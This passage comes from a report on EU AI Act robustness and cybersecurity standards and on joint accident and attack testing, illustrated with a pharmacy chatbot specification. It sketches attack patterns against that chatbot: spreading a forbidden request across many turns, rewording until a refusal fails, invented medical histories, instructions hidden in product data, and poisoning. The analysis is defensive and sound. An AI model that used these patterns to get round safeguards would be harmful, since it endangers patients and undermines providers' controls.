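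According to the amending law, one reason for the delay is that technical standards were late. Standards matter because Article 15 sets no numbers or tests. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally accepted, is presumed to comply with the law.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023, and that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to finish by the end of 2026, including having a small group of experts complete six of the most delayed drafts. A year later, only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

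### Which draft standard covers robustness

Sources disagree about what the draft prEN 18229-2 covers because the plan has changed. An earlier list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, divided the AI trustworthiness framework into two parts, the second on accuracy and robustness. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed Part 2 as transparency. One page of *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary of a standard on transparency.

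Accuracy and robustness now have separate parts. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4, and DIN lists robustness as Part 5.

| Part of EN 18229 | Earlier plan | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Logging |
| 2 | Accuracy and robustness | Transparency |
| 3 | None | Human oversight |
| 4 | None | Accuracy |
| 5 | None | Robustness |

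DIN began its project for Part 5 on 4 August 2026 and lists no draft. But DIN (2026) published a draft of the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, in May and accepted comments until 15 July. iTeh Standards (*prEN 18282*) forecasts that the final standard will be published on 12 January 2027. Until then the text may change, and following it creates no presumption of compliance.

The draft European standard is meant to support paragraph 5. It has sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack that the paragraph names. Its testing requirements include poisoning tests, adversarial tests and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. One section deals with what the attacker is assumed to know, so the draft adopts the security researchers' threat model. The draft accepts that no one can eliminate every risk, and lets providers use alternative measures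 if they can justify them.

The draft also fills some gaps that Nolte and colleagues identified. They noted that paragraph 5 requires only technical measures, while paragraph 4 also requires organisational ones. The draft covers both, although its annex of organisational controls is only advisory. They also found "model flaws" unclear and proposed reading the term as flaws that make an attack possible. The draft similarly defines a model flaw as a weakness that someone exploits, but a note adds that such flaws exist independently of attacks. A flaw that causes an accident presumably falls under the robustness standard.

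Other definitions in the draft depend on intent to different degrees. It defines cybersecurity for AI as resilience against "malicious third parties". Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a system retrieves during use, so it covers a forged guideline but not an outdated one. However, it defines an adversarial example as any input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so an image with ordinary noise from a mobile X-ray machine could meet it.

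A cybersecurity incident doesn't need an attacker either. The standard defines it as any event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity (accuracy and completeness) or availability of the system or its assets. An employee who corrupts the guideline store by mistake would therefore cause a cybersecurity incident, even though the standard defines cybersecurity itself in terms of malice.

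### Separate or joint assessment

Testing for accidents and testing for attacks require different expertise. A statistician can work out how many Philips images a mammography test needs, while a security tester knows how to adapt an attack after each failure. A natural failure rate comes with a margin of error, but a failed attack shows only that this attacker did not succeed with these methods. Combining the two results in one score could hide a serious weakness, as it would for CARD-Deck, which has high accuracy on shifted images.

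Incident reporting is another reason to keep the categories apart. A hospital that discovers a scanner problem should warn every other hospital with the same scanner straight away. If it discovers a working attack, publishing the details before the provider has a fix could help others copy it.

Liability often depends on intent as well. If a forged guideline harms a patient, the forger is an obvious person to blame. If the guideline was outdated instead, there is no forger, and blame may fall on the people who maintained the store and the provider who designed the search.

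But an accident and an attack can look identical when they happen. If a doctor notices that the assistant has recommended the wrong drug, the hospital may have to stop using the assistant before anyone knows why it failed. A reporting system that requires the hospital to choose between "accident" and "attack" on the first day will collect many wrong answers. The draft standard's broad definition of an incident suits this situation better than its narrow definition of cybersecurity.

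Separate assessments can also miss the side effects of a defence. Adversarial training can make a classifier depend more on backgrounds, and a strict filter against jailbreaks can block harmless questions. If one team tests attacks and another tests ordinary use, each may report success without noticing that its preferred method worsens the other's results. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI risk management should include both safety and security, partly because a safeguard that reduces accidental harm can still fail against an attacker.

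The amended AI Act considers intent when it regulates deployers but largely ignores it for providers. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to recital 12 of the amending law, the ban on use applies to deployers who use a system for the purpose of generating such material, and doesn't cover accidental generation. But a provider whose system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material needs adequate safeguards even if the provider never intended this use. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification.

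This is a sensible model for robustness in general. The arguments for separation mostly concern who does the testing, how to report the results and what happens after a failure. None of them requires separate lists of failures to look for. Developers could keep one list and record two results for each failure, one for ordinary use and one for attacks.

Separate working groups are writing the European standards for cybersecurity and for robustness, and the two sets will probably appear at different times. Providers may therefore have detailed rules for testing against attackers well before they have any for testing against natural changes, such as a different scanner.

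### Starting from the task

Xian and colleagues offer a way to build a joint list. They examined over 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence of robustness was consistent performance on several datasets, reported for 33.3% of the models. Only 9.8% were tested on data from an outside site, 5.9% on shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data. These percentages would fit a sample of 51 models, which would mean that only three were tested on shifted data.

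Xian and colleagues point out that consistent performance on several datasets is weak evidence of robustness, because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. For example, three collections of mammograms might all come from Siemens machines, and good results on all three would not show how well a model works on images from Philips machines.

Their alternative is a robustness specification, a list of the situations in which a model for a particular task most needs to keep working. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers who can't check everything start with the most important cases. Each entry, called a priority, pairs something that could degrade the model with the aspect of performance that needs protecting. Developers then turn each priority into a few quantitative tests.

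Standard adversarial tests allow any change within a set distance of the original, such as a certain number of character edits to a medical record or a certain Euclidean distance for a scan. Many of these changes would never occur in practice. Xian and colleagues would rather test medical records with typos and distracting medical terms than with random strings, and test scans with common scanner faults. The two approaches overlap, since a realistic typo is also a small edit.

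A priority doesn't depend on the cause of the problem. For example, testing whether the model notices an impossible dose covers both a nurse mistyping the dose and an attacker changing it.

One of the sample specifications is for an assistant that drafts reports on MRI scans. It includes scans from the four leading scanner vendors, common imaging faults, and cropped or low-resolution images. A similar requirement for mammography could have revealed the gap between Siemens and Philips machines before the product reached Swiss clinics. But none of the ten entries covers a scan deliberately altered to change the diagnosis.

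### A pharmacy chatbot

The other sample specification has nine entries and is for a chatbot that helps customers request over-the-counter medicines. The table gives an ordinary and a hostile case for each entry, where both exist. The cases and the classification are illustrations and aren't part of the original specification.

| What the chatbot must handle | Ordinary case | Hostile case | Type |
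|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 turns of conversation | A customer mentions an allergy early on and the chatbot loses track of it | Someone reveals a forbidden request a little at a time | Both |
| Specialist vocabulary and major brands | A customer uses an unfamiliar brand name | None obvious | Natural |
| Missing patient information | A customer forgets to give their age | Someone withholds their age to avoid a refusal | Both |
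| Drug combinations, quantities and dosage limits | A parent asks whether two cold remedies are safe together | Someone tries to get approval for more than the limit | Both |
| Drug interactions and patient history | A customer takes a blood thinner and asks for a painkiller | Someone invents a medical history | Both |
| Stock and provider preference | The usual product has sold out | None obvious for a customer | Natural |
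| No authority over prescription drugs | A customer doesn't know that a drug needs a prescription | Someone knows and asks anyway | Both |
| Paraphrases and typos | A customer types in a hurry | Someone tries different wordings until one works | Both |
| Off-topic requests and non-existent drugs | A customer misremembers a name | Someone tries to use the chatbot for another purpose | Both |

Seven of the nine entries have both a natural and a hostile version, and the other two have only a natural one, so a developer with separate natural and adversarial test plans would have to list most of them twice. The list also shows how much security depends on ordinary competence. For example, a chatbot that loses track of a user's allergy in a long conversation may also fail to notice that someone is building up a forbidden request piece by piece.

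Xian and colleagues consider it enough, for efficiency, to test for the problems developers commonly expect in deployment. This is reasonable for ordinary use, where common problems account for most failures. It is much less safe against attackers, who look for problems the developer did not expect.

The prescription-drug entry shows why a pass mark of 99.9% might be good enough for honest customers but far too low for attackers. Suppose the chatbot wrongly accepts one in 1,000 randomly worded requests for these drugs. If 10,000 customers a month ask by mistake, it makes about ten errors, which a pharmacist can probably catch. But someone who keeps trying new wordings has a 63% chance of succeeding within 1,000 independent tries, and a better chance if the refusals contain hints.

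Attackers can also combine entries. Someone might misspell the name of a prescription drug, invent a medical history and ask for the drug only in the eleventh turn. A chatbot that passes all nine tests separately can still fail on a combination, and nine entries form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. Ordinary customers also produce combinations, but they don't search for ones that make the chatbot fail.

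Attackers can see from a published specification where testing stopped. This one commits the developer to tests of up to 12 turns, so the thirteenth is an obvious place to try. The developer could end every conversation after 12 turns, which would also protect confused customers.

The list also covers only what customers type. A supplier could hide an instruction in a product description that the chatbot reads, or change the stock data to favour its own brand. Someone could have poisoned the model's training data years earlier. Customers who do nothing wrong would receive bad advice, and the nine entries might not reveal the cause.

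Developers can fix part of this by extending the specification. For each entry, they could state an acceptable failure rate in ordinary use, then separately report how often an attacker succeeds with a specified number of tries, a specified level of knowledge about the system and the chance to learn from refusals. The attack tests in prEN 18282 could supply these conditions. Developers could also list every source the chatbot reads and test what happens if someone tampers with each source.

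No list can include an attack that nobody has thought of, so some testers should work without the specification and try to cause harm in any way they can. When they succeed, the developer can add the failure to the list and test for it after every change to the model, its documents or its tools.
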